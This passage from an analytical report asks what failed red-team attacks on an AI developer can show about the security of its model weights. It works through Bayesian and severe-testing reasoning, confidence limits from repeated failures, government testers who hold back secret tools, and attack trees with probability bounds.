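| The limited attacker can win | 0.167 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Only the full attacker can win | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Neither can win | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.029 |

Fast detection raises the probability that the weights are safe from the full attacker from 0.083 to 0.16. This increase is larger than the one from the failure itself, and the new probability exceeds 0.10, the most that a perfect test's verdict alone could have produced. "Only the full attacker" is now four and a half times as probable as "neither", down from nine times.

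If the defenders were slow to notice the attack, the reviewer's probability that the developer could stop a state falls from 0.05 to 0.029. A failed attack can therefore lower a reader's confidence in the developer's defenses against a state. If a developer reports that the attack failed but withholds the record of how it unfolded, the missing details may count against the developer.

Fast detection is much weaker evidence of a strong defence if the testers used noisy tools. Its probability might then be 0.95 if neither attacker can win and 0.9 in the other two cases, so seeing it would raise the probability that neither can win only from 0.083 to 0.088. The reviewer should set these probabilities before opening the log. Almost any log of several weeks' work contains something impressive, and a reviewer who looks first can easily decide afterwards that a strong defence would have produced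 it.

Evaluators also need to check why an attack failed. *SoK* (2026), a study of how laboratories evaluate security products under an international scheme called the Common Criteria, observes that such testing consists mostly of staging forbidden events and watching the product refuse them. A refusal counts only if it happens for the right reason. A device that is supposed to reject a faulty security certificate has not passed if it rejects the certificate because of an unrelated error. Similarly, a red team's attempt to copy the weights may fail because a server was down for maintenance. The verdict would be the same as if an access control had stopped the testers, but it would not show that the control works.

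*SoK* adds that refusals are harder to document than successes. A successful connection is its own evidence, but a correct refusal on an encrypted channel may look like a connection that closed for no visible reason. A tester who fails to copy the weights may therefore have only a broken connection to show, and the reviewer will often need the defenders' logs to find out which control was responsible.

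### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a way to judge a test without first assigning probabilities to the three cases. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim has passed a test that it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. The test's severity is the probability that it would have shown the claim to be false if the claim were false.

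For the limited attacker, the claim is that someone with the testers' means cannot copy the weights. If that were false, the testers would have had an 80 per cent chance of showing it. The claim has therefore passed a fairly severe test, and the failed attack is evidence for it. In *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd stop)* (2018), Mayo endorses this positive conclusion as well as the negative one, holding that a claim has evidence in its favour to the extent that it survives stringent scrutiny.

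The 80 per cent figure needs its own evidence. ISACA's *The Validity of Penetration Tests* warns that market and compliance pressure can make test results less valid, for instance when a company wants a test mainly to satisfy a standard. If the testers had only a 40 per cent chance of finding an open route, their failure would raise the probability that the weights are safe from the limited attacker from 0.50 to 0.63, instead of 0.83.

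Selective reporting also reduces severity. Suppose the developer hired three such teams to work independently, and planned to announce any failure and keep quiet about successes. Even if the limited attacker could win, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one team would fail. The severity of the announced test is therefore 51 per cent, although the team that failed worked just as hard. A reviewer should ask how many tests the developer commissioned, including unreported ones.

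The claim about the full attacker is that even someone with the excluded vectors cannot copy the weights. If this is false because the limited attacker can copy them, the testers would probably have discovered that. But if only the full attacker can copy them, the testers were guaranteed to fail, so the test had zero severity with respect to that possibility. Mayo (2024) treats it as a minimal principle that we have no evidence for a claim if little or nothing was done that would have revealed its flaws.

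Mayo also describes a fallacy that closely fits the developer's announcement. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is a mistake to treat it as strong evidence that 90 per cent of swans are white, because it does almost nothing to rule out other percentages. A developer makes the same mistake if it considers only whether its weights are safe from everyone or vulnerable to the limited attacker. The failed attack is five times as likely in the first case as in the second, but that comparison leaves out the case in which only the full attacker can succeed.

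Mayo's approach differs from the Bayesian one because severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and a claim can be probable without anyone having tested it well. A confident developer might start with probabilities of 0.10 for "the limited attacker can win", 0.10 for "only the full attacker" and 0.80 for "neither". After the same failed attack, it calculates that its weights are safe from a state with probability 0.87. The arithmetic is correct, but the developer already held a probability of 0.80 before the test, so the failed attack added only 0.07.

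## What repeated failed attacks can put a number on

A developer might respond to doubts about one failed attack by commissioning more attacks. If ten red teams in a row fail to copy the weights, a standard formula gives an upper limit on the chance that the next such attack would succeed. However, the formula relies on assumptions that red-team campaigns rarely satisfy, and the limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

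### From failures to an upper limit

Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be a strange coincidence. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would give the observed run a chance of less than 5 per cent. The largest value that survives is the one for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives

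*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper confidence limit. When *n* is large it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can conclude that its risk is at most about 3 per cent, but not that it is zero.

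| Failed attempts | Upper limit on *p* | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Unusable (300%) |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A single failed campaign therefore limits the next team's chance of success to 95 per cent, which is almost no limit. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 failed campaigns, which would last more than five and a half years if run one after another at five weeks each. Lowering it to 1 per cent would take nearly 29 years and about 9,000 person-weeks, more work than RAND allows for a standard state operation (OC4).

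After ten failures, *p* could be 26 per cent, but it could also be zero, so the limit is not an estimate of *p*. The formula also doesn't give a 95 per cent probability that *p* is below the limit, since that would require a starting belief about *p*. In the three-case example, one failure could raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.83 only because the reviewer had supplied starting probabilities and a judgement of the testers' skill.

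### Choosing what to count

A developer can make the limit look much better by counting units smaller than a campaign, such as individual emails. Suppose the testers send one deceptive email to 299 employees, and nobody gives up a password. The formula suits this case fairly well if the employees are picked at random, because they mostly decide independently. The developer can conclude that at most 1 per cent of its staff would fall for that email.

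But an attacker may need only one password. If 1 per cent of staff would fall for the email, an attacker who sends it to another 299 people has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one password. Counting the whole campaign as one failed attempt gives the same limit. Splitting it into smaller attempts lowers the limit for each attempt but not for the campaign, because a real attacker can make just as many attempts. After *n* failures, the limit on the chance of at least one success in *m* further attempts is 1 − 0.05<sup>*m*/*n*</sup>, which is 95 per cent whenever *m* equals *n*.

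### Why red-team campaigns break the assumptions

Testers tend to have the same ideas. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 13 students attacked a computer network. Nine of them restarted a workstation in a mode that gives its user full control, and all nine succeeded. If the owner had blocked that method, all nine would have failed. Someone who counted these as nine independent failures would have calculated an upper limit of 28 per cent on the success rate, although the nine attempts would have provided little more evidence than one.

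Hiring the same team again has a similar drawback. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) point out in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that attackers do not retry an attack that has failed, so successive attempts are not independent. A returning team must either repeat itself or try ideas it considered less promising the first time. But it will also know the system better, so its second failure could be more informative than its first.

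The system also changes between tests. Thirty campaigns of five weeks take almost three years, during which the developer will probably train new models, buy new hardware and replace some of its staff. The early failed attacks would then have tested a system that no longer exists. If one team succeeds and the developer repairs the flaw, the developer cannot simply delete that test and keep the earlier failures. It is safest to restart the count with the repaired system.

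The most serious problem is that a real attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights on ten systems, and an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success on nine of them and a 60 per cent chance on the tenth. Testers who pick systems at random succeed in 6.9 per cent of attempts, so there is a 12 per cent chance that thirty tests all fail. If they do, the developer would calculate an upper limit of 9.5 per cent on the success rate. That limit is correct for an attack on a randomly chosen system, but an attacker who finds out which system is weak has a 60 per cent chance of success.

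### Measuring effort instead of attempts

Counting attempts also gives one that took an afternoon the same weight as one that took a year. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a measure of security like the ones engineers use for reliability, such as the average time until a machine next fails. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead of time, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach.

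If *E* is the effort that the next breach will take, the security function is *R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*), the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort *e*. Effort includes money, time, and the attacker's skill and experience, so it can describe attacks that elapsed time measures poorly. A bribe's chance of success, for example, depends on its size, though offering it takes only a moment. An attacker who plants malicious code may do all the work before the system is running, and practising on a different system also counts as effort. The measure can therefore cover recruitment and implants in principle, but a red team that is not allowed to use them produces no data about them.

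Combining money, time and skill into one quantity is difficult, and some product evaluators do it by awarding points. For a rough calculation, person-weeks will do. The simplest assumption is that each person-week has the same chance of producing a breach, however many have gone before. The formula for repeated attempts then works for effort too, with person-weeks in place of *m* and *n*. These are the limits after the example's failed test of thirty person-weeks:

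| Effort by an attacker using the testers' methods | Upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| Half a person-week (one person for a few days) | 5% |
| 3 person-weeks (one person for three weeks) | 26% |
| 30 person-weeks (the red team again) | 95% |
| 130 person-weeks (ten people for three months) | Over 99.99% |

The developer may be far safer than these limits suggest, but the test gives a reassuring figure only for an attacker who gives up within days, which is about the effort of an amateur (OC1).

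The chance of a breach may change over time, however. Littlewood and colleagues expect attackers to begin with the attacks that seem most likely to work for the least effort, which would make success less likely as time passes. Attackers also learn from their failures, which would make success more likely. The two effects might cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues leave that question to experiments. If the best ideas do come first, the table understates the risk from short attacks and overstates the risk from long ones that use the same methods.

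The constant-rate assumption also treats many small attacks as equivalent to one large attack, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that they are. About 173 tests like the one in the example would add up to the 5,200 person-weeks of an OC4 operation. But each team would stop after five weeks, so none could attempt an attack that takes a year to prepare.

Other researchers have used red teams to study how much effort an attack takes. Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed "adversary work factor", the amount of work an attacker needs to defeat a defence, as a security metric in a paper for the NSPW 2000 workshop. If testers copy the weights after twenty person-weeks, the developer knows that twenty can be enough. If they give up after thirty, the work factor remains unmeasured because they stopped before reaching it.

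Thirty person-weeks is not a minimum for other attackers either, since a bribed administrator might copy the files in an afternoon. For a similar reason, the attack metrics in *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), from the US laboratory Sandia, describe the capabilities and commitment that a particular attack requires. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005), the expected time to break into a component likewise depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the component's known and visible flaws. The same server can therefore have a different expected time for each level of skill.

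### The student intrusion experiments

To observe how attackers' effort relates to breaches, Olovsson and colleagues recruited final-year computer engineering students to attack a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server while other people were using it. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. They had to work separately, avoid unacceptable disruption, and report the time they spent and what they hoped to gain. The researchers paid those who followed the rules and offered a prize for the best results.

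At first the researchers set no end date, because they thought a deadline might make the students behave unnaturally. After about five weeks the students had nearly stopped attacking, so the researchers announced that three weeks were left. The 13 active students submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports in seven weeks, almost half of them in the first few days.

About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students already knew or could carry out with existing software. Seven of the nine students who took over a workstation then gained control of the whole system. Six ran a program that guesses passwords, and four of them reported success. Another student recorded what people typed and obtained 28 passwords, including the system owner's.

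The reports also showed that attempts are hard to count. Some students counted taking over a workstation and then the server as one attack, while others counted two. Olovsson and colleagues concluded that the totals meant little on their own.

Student experiments of this kind led to a theory of how attacks unfold. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) divide an attack into a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase. They expect attackers to succeed rarely while learning, considerably more often with standard attacks, and rarely once they have to innovate. Their companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase more to luck than to deliberate action.

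During the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of a breach in the next hour never changed. The table of person-weeks relies on that assumption, so the data give the assumption some support, but only for standard attacks. The attackers were also undergraduates, and they could often break into the systems. *On the modelling of preventive security* (Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) reports a similar experiment on a network of personal computers, again with undergraduate attackers. Littlewood and colleagues had advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those suffer enough breaches to study, whereas a developer guarding model weights hopes to have none.

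If the three phases also apply to professional red teams, a reviewer should ask which phase the testers had reached. A team that had never seen a large training cluster might spend three of its five weeks learning how one works, leaving only twelve of its thirty person-weeks for attacking it. Testers who had used up their standard methods would probably keep failing even if a route to the weights existed, because inventing a new attack is slow.

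A state service may have found its zero-days and trained its recruiters years before attacking, so an attack the testers would have to invent could be routine for the state. The testers' success rate in any phase is therefore a poor guide to the state's.

### Attacks from a different repertoire

Software engineers face the same difficulty when people use a program in a new way. Suppose a payroll program pays monthly salaries correctly but gets half of all redundancy payments wrong. Engineers test it on 10,000 monthly salaries, find no errors, and calculate that it fails at most 0.03 per cent of the time. Then a company closing a factory starts using it, and one in five of its payments is for redundancy. The program now fails 10 per cent of the time, although nobody has changed it and the engineers' calculation was correct.

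A system's operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in use. A failure rate holds only for the profile it was measured under. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, a system has no single reliability figure, and that a security figure must likewise be given for a specified threatening environment.

A red team's profile is the mix of attacks it tries. Excluded vectors have zero share in that mix, as do any permitted attacks the team never tried, and *Red Team Methodology* warns that even a capable team may leave some out. Suppose thirty independent campaigns have failed, which puts an upper limit of 9.5 per cent on the success rate of the tested methods. A different attacker uses an excluded vector in a share *w* of its campaigns, and the tests place no limit on how often those succeed. The limit on this attacker's overall success rate is therefore *w*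 + (1 − *w*) × 9.5 per cent. That is 19 per cent if one campaign in ten uses an excluded vector, and 55 per cent if half do. The attacker chooses *w*, and one that has read the developer's announcement has good reason to choose 1, which raises the limit to 100 per cent.

The student experiment shows how much one exclusion can matter. Restarting a workstation to take it over requires physical access, so if the researchers had barred the students from touching the machines, nine of the 13 would have lost an attack that worked every time. The network would have appeared much more secure with the same defences.

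Even the limited attacker's profile changes over time. Attackers abandon methods that no longer look promising and invent others that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined. Littlewood and colleagues hold that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability calculations assume. They do not think this necessarily rules out using probability, since engineers also meet inputs they did not anticipate. If many minor attackers arrive one after another, an owner might be justified in assuming a constant rate of breaches per unit of effort. That assumption could fit the ordinary criminals who probe a developer's login page every day, but not a state service that attacks once with its own methods.

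Military testers have also tried to borrow from reliability engineering. According to *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, earlier projects described system performance in cyber tests with measures such as the mean time between failures. The article emphasises a test's coverage (how much of the range of possibilities it includes) and its power (its chance of detecting a problem that exists). Running more campaigns under the same rules increases power against the permitted attacks but still covers none of the excluded ones.

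### What a number may describe

A percentage calculated from repeated failures can describe *p*<sub>L</sub>, the limited attacker's chance of stealing the weights from the tested system with as much effort as the testers spent.

A presentation by Sanders on testing secure systems quotes a requirement with similar conditions. A message-passing system must keep all its critical functions working under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning. It must also stop 95 per cent of attacks from reaching their goals for 12 hours. To demonstrate the second part with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 59 independent attacks without a success, and the result would not apply beyond 12 hours.

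The developer in the example has run one campaign, so its upper limit on *p*<sub>L</sub> is 95 per cent, which is hardly worth publishing. Repeating the test enough times with sufficiently different teams may justify a much smaller upper limit. But that limit would not automatically apply to a later version of the system, and, like a single failed test, it would place no upper limit on *p*<sub>F</sub>, the full attacker's chance of success.

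## When a government tester cannot say what it held back

An intelligence or military unit may have the zero-days, implants and trained recruiters that commercial testers lack, so a developer might ask one to test its defenses against an attacker with all of these. If the unit copies the weights, the developer learns that a state can do so. If the unit fails, the developer needs to know whether it used its best tools, and the unit will probably refuse to say.

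### Why an agency keeps its best tools out of a test

An agency that uses a secret tool against a developer may reveal it to anyone who can see the developer's systems. The developer's security staff keep logs of network traffic and copies of suspicious files. Some security products send such files to their manufacturers, and a cloud provider may record activity on the machines it rents out. A hostile state that has already broken into the developer's systems could watch the test and copy the tool.

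An agency whose tool is exposed can lose more than the tool. Defenders who learn to recognise it can search old records for its traces, and may discover other operations in which the agency used it. Criminals can also use a leaked tool. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* mentions the theft of EternalBlue, an attack tool belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). After the Shadow Brokers group leaked it, attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, which cost industry hundreds of millions of dollars. An agency that remembers this will hesitate to put a similar tool on a private company's computers, even though EternalBlue did not leak through a test.

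The agency also has other plans for its tools, so testing a friendly company is a poor reason to risk exposing a flaw it could use elsewhere. In a 2017 blog post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the spotlight* (2017), the White House official Rob Joyce discussed keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

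Even a list of what the agency left out could reveal its tools. If the agency reported that it had held back an attack on the developer's login software, the developer and the software's vendor would know where to look for a flaw. A reviewer who marks each vector may therefore have to mark most of the important ones "unknown".

### How the US and Britain decide which flaws to keep

Both countries have published their procedures for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. The American one is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, "equities" being the competing interests that officials weigh. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), applies to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. It favours disclosure unless the government has "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Several agencies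 take part, and the NSA runs the secretariat.

Britain followed a year later. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018), the country's signals-intelligence agency and its cyber-security arm, published their Equities Process and said that they do not disclose every flaw they find. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, from the office that oversees the British agencies' use of their powers, describes three bodies. A panel of technical experts and a board that includes other departments take part in the decisions, and a committee chaired by the head of the NCSC checks that the process works and can hear difficult cases. The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, and keeping a flaw requires a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

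A reader can learn little about a test from these procedures. An agency that decides to keep a flaw secret must still decide whether to use it against a company that has asked for an attack. An outsider cannot tell whether the agency would consider the test a good use of the flaw or a needless risk of exposing it.

The procedures also cover only flaws in technology, so they have no bearing on whether the agency tried to recruit an employee or enter a building. SecurityWeek reports that each country exempts from its procedures any flaws the other has shared with it. An agency would presumably need its ally's consent to use such a flaw in a test or mention it afterwards.

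The procedures also give the public few figures to work with. Sean Sullivan, a security adviser at the company F-Secure, told SecurityWeek that governments should publish how many flaws they disclose and how many they keep. Those totals would help readers judge the policy, but readers still would not know whether the agency had used any of the retained flaws in a particular test.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

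Suppose that an agency using its full capability has a 0.9 chance of copying the weights if the full attacker could copy them, and no chance if the full attacker could not. For a reader who is sure that the agency used everything, a failed attack is then strong evidence that the developer can resist the full attacker. The failure has a probability of 1 if the developer can resist and 0.1 if it cannot, so it favours resistance by 10 to 1.

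Let *q* be the chance that the agency used its full capability, and assume for now that it could not have won otherwise. If the full attacker could win, the agency fails with probability 0.1*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 − 0.9*q*. The failure therefore favours resistance by 1/(1 − 0.9*q*) to 1. The last column below starts from the 0.05 probability of resistance in the earlier three-case example.

| Chance that the agency used its full capability | How far a failed attack favours resistance | Probability of resistance afterwards |
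|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 to 1 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 5.3 to 1 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 0.087 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 0.055 |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 0.05 |

For a reader who is 90 per cent sure, instead of certain, that the agency used its full strength, the 10-to-1 ratio falls by almost half. Against a vulnerable developer, an agency at full strength would rarely fail, while one that held back would always fail, so even a small chance that it held back accounts for much of the probability of failure.

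The failure is also a reason to suspect that the agency held back. A reader who began with a 0.05 probability of resistance and a 50 per cent chance that the agency had used everything should lower that chance to about 13 per cent after the attack fails.

The agency can win without its secret tools, because ordinary methods work against many companies, so it is too pessimistic to assume otherwise. In the three-case example, the commercial team's failure favoured resistance to the full attacker by about 1.7 to 1. If the agency's ordinary methods were equally good, its failure would favour resistance by 2.9 to 1 when *q* is 50 per cent, and by 1.9 to 1 when *q* is 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, nearly all the evidence comes from methods the agency has little need to hide.

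Secrecy weakens the evidence from a successful attack much less than the evidence from a failed one, but if the agency will not explain how it got in, the developer may not be able to fix the vulnerability.

The reader still has to choose a value for *q*. Chris Morales, of the security company Vectra, told SecurityWeek that attackers save zero-days for their most critical needs, and a test is seldom one. The Pentagon's red teams could not routinely operate at the level of an advanced state, even when testing their own military's networks. Without a statement from the agency, 10 per cent is probably a better guess for *q* than 90.

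### Four ways to report the test

The agency could state a ceiling, meaning the most powerful class of means it used. If it says that it used nothing beyond the reach of a criminal syndicate (OC3), the reader knows not to draw conclusions about attacks by states. Naming such a broad class reveals little about what the agency held back, but if the ceiling varied between clients, a hostile state might work out which clients run software that the agency can attack. The agency should also state a floor, such as a list of ordinary methods that it tried at full strength, because the ceiling doesn't show how close to it the testers came. A floor would also make it harder for the agency to aim low, which it has an incentive to do because an easy test saves staff time and puts no valuable tools at risk.

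A reviewer cleared to see secret material could instead examine the full list of what the testers used and withheld, mark each vector, and publish only a conclusion. If readers trust the reviewer, they learn more this way than from a ceiling. British oversight suggests that such a reviewer can criticise an agency in public without exposing its tools. IPCO visited GCHQ twice in 2019. Without identifying any flaws, it reported that it had seen careful decisions about individual ones, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing their combined risk over time.

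The main risk of a leak is that one more person knows, and has notes on, what the agency can do. The reviewer may also go easy on an agency that controls access to future work, so it matters who appoints the reviewer. Britain's oversight of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei is a possible model. The HCSEC Oversight Board supervised a centre that examined Huawei's products. Its chair was the head of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. Both sides had a seat, but if GCHQ tested an AI developer, the same arrangement would put the tester in charge of its own review.

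The agency could also say, with only a yes or no, whether it believes it could have copied the weights with the means it left out. Suppose it says no 80 per cent of the time when it could not have copied them, and 20 per cent of the time when it could. A "no" would then favour resistance by 4 to 1, which is better evidence than a failed attack at *q* = 50 per cent.

But those percentages depend on an agency that has reasons to mislead. If the agency says yes, the developer learns that a route exists and might find and close it through a thorough search. An agency that wants to protect the route may therefore say no. An agency that wants developers to spend more on security may always say yes, and no observation could prove it wrong, as Herley pointed out about claims of what attackers can do. The agency could reveal less by answering for several developers together, for instance by saying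 that it could have robbed at least two out of six, but readers would then learn less about each one.

An agency's silence about what it held back reveals nothing if it stays silent after every test. But if it speaks up whenever it has held nothing back, readers can infer from its silence that it held something back. Silence also lets the developer imply that the agency tried as hard as it could, and the agency has little reason to correct that impression. When the agency is silent, a reader should therefore treat every secret vector as untried.

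Giving both a ceiling and a floor is probably the best routine choice, because it takes little effort and reveals little. A developer that wants to claim resistance to state attackers would also need a reviewer with a security clearance.

### Whether a government test is still better than a commercial one

A government team may be the better choice even if it doesn't use its secret tools. It may know from classified reports how foreign intelligence services behave, and its operators may have more practice against well-defended targets. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A test is one way to share that expertise without handing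 over the classified reports.

The missing zero-days may also matter less than they seem to. Morales called deceiving people the most successful way to break in, and said that most attackers would rather trick an employee than waste a zero-day. A government test that relies on deception could therefore resemble many real state operations, though a state could still use its other tools if deception failed.

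The developer benefits mostly by learning about ordinary attacks. In the three-case example, a government team might have a 95 per cent chance of finding a route open to the limited attacker, instead of 80 per cent. If it found none, the probability that the weights are safe from that attacker would rise to 0.95, instead of 0.83. But no team working under the same rules could raise the probability that the weights are safe from the full attacker above 0.10.

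The case against a government test is that the public may overestimate what a failed attack shows. People who hear that an intelligence agency could not steal the weights will think of the agency's most famous abilities. If they assume a 90 per cent chance that it used them when the right figure is 10 per cent, they will take a probability of resistance of 0.22 from the table instead of 0.055. A commercial test with a published scope is less likely to cause this mistake. Because of the agency's name, reviewers may also not ask the questions about time, staffing and tools that they would ask any other tester.

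Both arguments can be right because they concern different audiences. The developer's engineers see the findings and can fix the problems, so they benefit from a skilled government team. Outsiders usually see only the agency's name and the result, so they may be better off with the commercial report unless the agency also states the class of methods it used.

### What is public about tests of AI developers' defences

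Governments test both AI models and computer networks, and the two kinds of test are easy to confuse. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA has a key role in the US government's new voluntary programme for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part. A company in the programme might truthfully announce that the NSA had tested its model, but a test of what a model can do gives no evidence about whether anyone can steal it.

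Less is public about tests of the developers' own security. Anthropic has described attacks by outside testers without giving the results. The security reviews that made news in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, but Anthropic says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Without that access, reviewers can judge a company by what it has disclosed and what people tell them, but they cannot watch its defences respond to an intruder. A government may also have tested a developer without announcing it.

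More outside scrutiny is coming, though perhaps not of this problem. On 29 September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems;
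- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- a committee of the board that oversees the others.

Mascellino does not mention theft of the weights, so an auditor could meet the commitment as described by examining the controls on a model's behaviour, without hiring anyone to break into the company.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

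The companies could still include the security of model weights in their January standards. Otherwise, a company could pass its audit in 2027 without anyone having tried to steal its weights. If the standards do cover weight security, auditors will need to say which attacks they tried and which they left out, and an auditor who relies on a government team will need one of the forms of reporting described above.

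## Dividing an attack tree into tested and untested routes

A reviewer can use an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps, to find out whether a state would have to get past the defence that stopped the testers. The reviewer draws every known route to the weights, marks the result on each step the red team tried, and looks for routes with no tested step.

### How an attack tree works

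Schneier (1999) uses the example of a safe in *Attack Trees*. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top, with four alternatives below it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. An attacker needs only one of them, so the goal is an OR node. An AND node joins steps that must all succeed. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, for example, an attacker must listen to the owner's conversation and also get the owner to say the combination.

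The analyst then gives each of the lowest steps a value and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any step below it is, and an AND node is possible only when all the steps below it are. If the values are costs, an OR node has the cost of the cheapest step below it, and an AND node has the total cost of the steps below it.

In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person better might raise the price of the bribe to $80,000, but the attacker could then open the safe for $60,000 by threatening them instead. Strengthening one branch of the tree helps a developer only until another branch becomes the easiest.

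The values also depend on the attacker. Schneier points out that organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, whereas bored graduate students don't usually resort to bribery or blackmail. A red team whose rules bar recruitment won't use those methods either.

### Routes and minimal attacks

Schneier described attack trees informally, and in 2005 Mauw and Oostdijk defined them formally in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. They define an attack as a collection of lowest-level steps that together reach the goal, and a tree's meaning as the set of all its attacks, which they call an attack suite.

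To work out the suite, an analyst works up from the bottom of the tree. At an OR node, the analyst pools the attacks from all the alternatives. At an AND node, they take one attack from each branch and merge them, in every possible combination. For breaking into a building, the suite might contain three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door.

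Under this definition, the layout of the tree does not matter. Two analysts may group the same attacks under different headings, and Mauw and Oostdijk give two rules for converting one tree into the other. One rule removes a heading that has a single set of steps beneath it. The other replaces an attack that contains a choice with a separate attack for each option. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two trees have the same attack suite exactly when these rules, applied in either direction, can turn one tree into the other.

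A successful attack may include steps that the attacker did not need. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, call an attack minimal if removing any one of its steps would make it fail. Every successful attack contains a minimal one, so a reviewer needs to consider only the minimal attacks, or routes. Engineers use a similar idea in fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failure of individual parts, and call the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident "minimal cut sets".

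When branches share steps, finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. A reviewer can still list the routes of a small tree by hand.

### How upper limits combine

Suppose tests have put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of completing each of two steps. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give formulas for combining the probabilities of independent events, meaning that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the other. They also warn that analysts often assume independence because it is convenient or because they have no data on how the events are related.

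There are also limits, called the Fréchet bounds, that hold however the events are related. Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* (2015) explains that the probability of two events both happening cannot exceed the smaller of their separate probabilities.

| Node | Upper limit if the steps are independent | Upper limit with no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AND | *ab* | The smaller of *a* and *b* |
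| OR | 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *a* + *b*, or 1 if the sum is larger |

The two columns can differ greatly. Ferson and colleagues take two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. The probability that both happen is 0.064 if they are independent, 0.22 if the rarer event occurs only together with the other, and zero if they cannot happen together.

An untested step's probability of success has an upper limit of 1 because no test has ruled out success, not because the step is expected to succeed. At an AND node, an untested step leaves the limit from the other steps unchanged. At an OR node, it raises the limit to 1, whatever the tests of the other branches showed.

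### A tree for stealing model weights

Imagine that a developer has tested three barriers, a barrier being a defence that an attacker must defeat to complete a step. The tests put these upper limits on the chance of success over a whole campaign:

- 0.3 for gaining a foothold in the network by phishing (sending deceptive emails);
- 0.4 for moving from that foothold to the servers that store the weights;
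- 0.2 for sending the weights out past the outbound controls, which restrict and monitor the data leaving the network.

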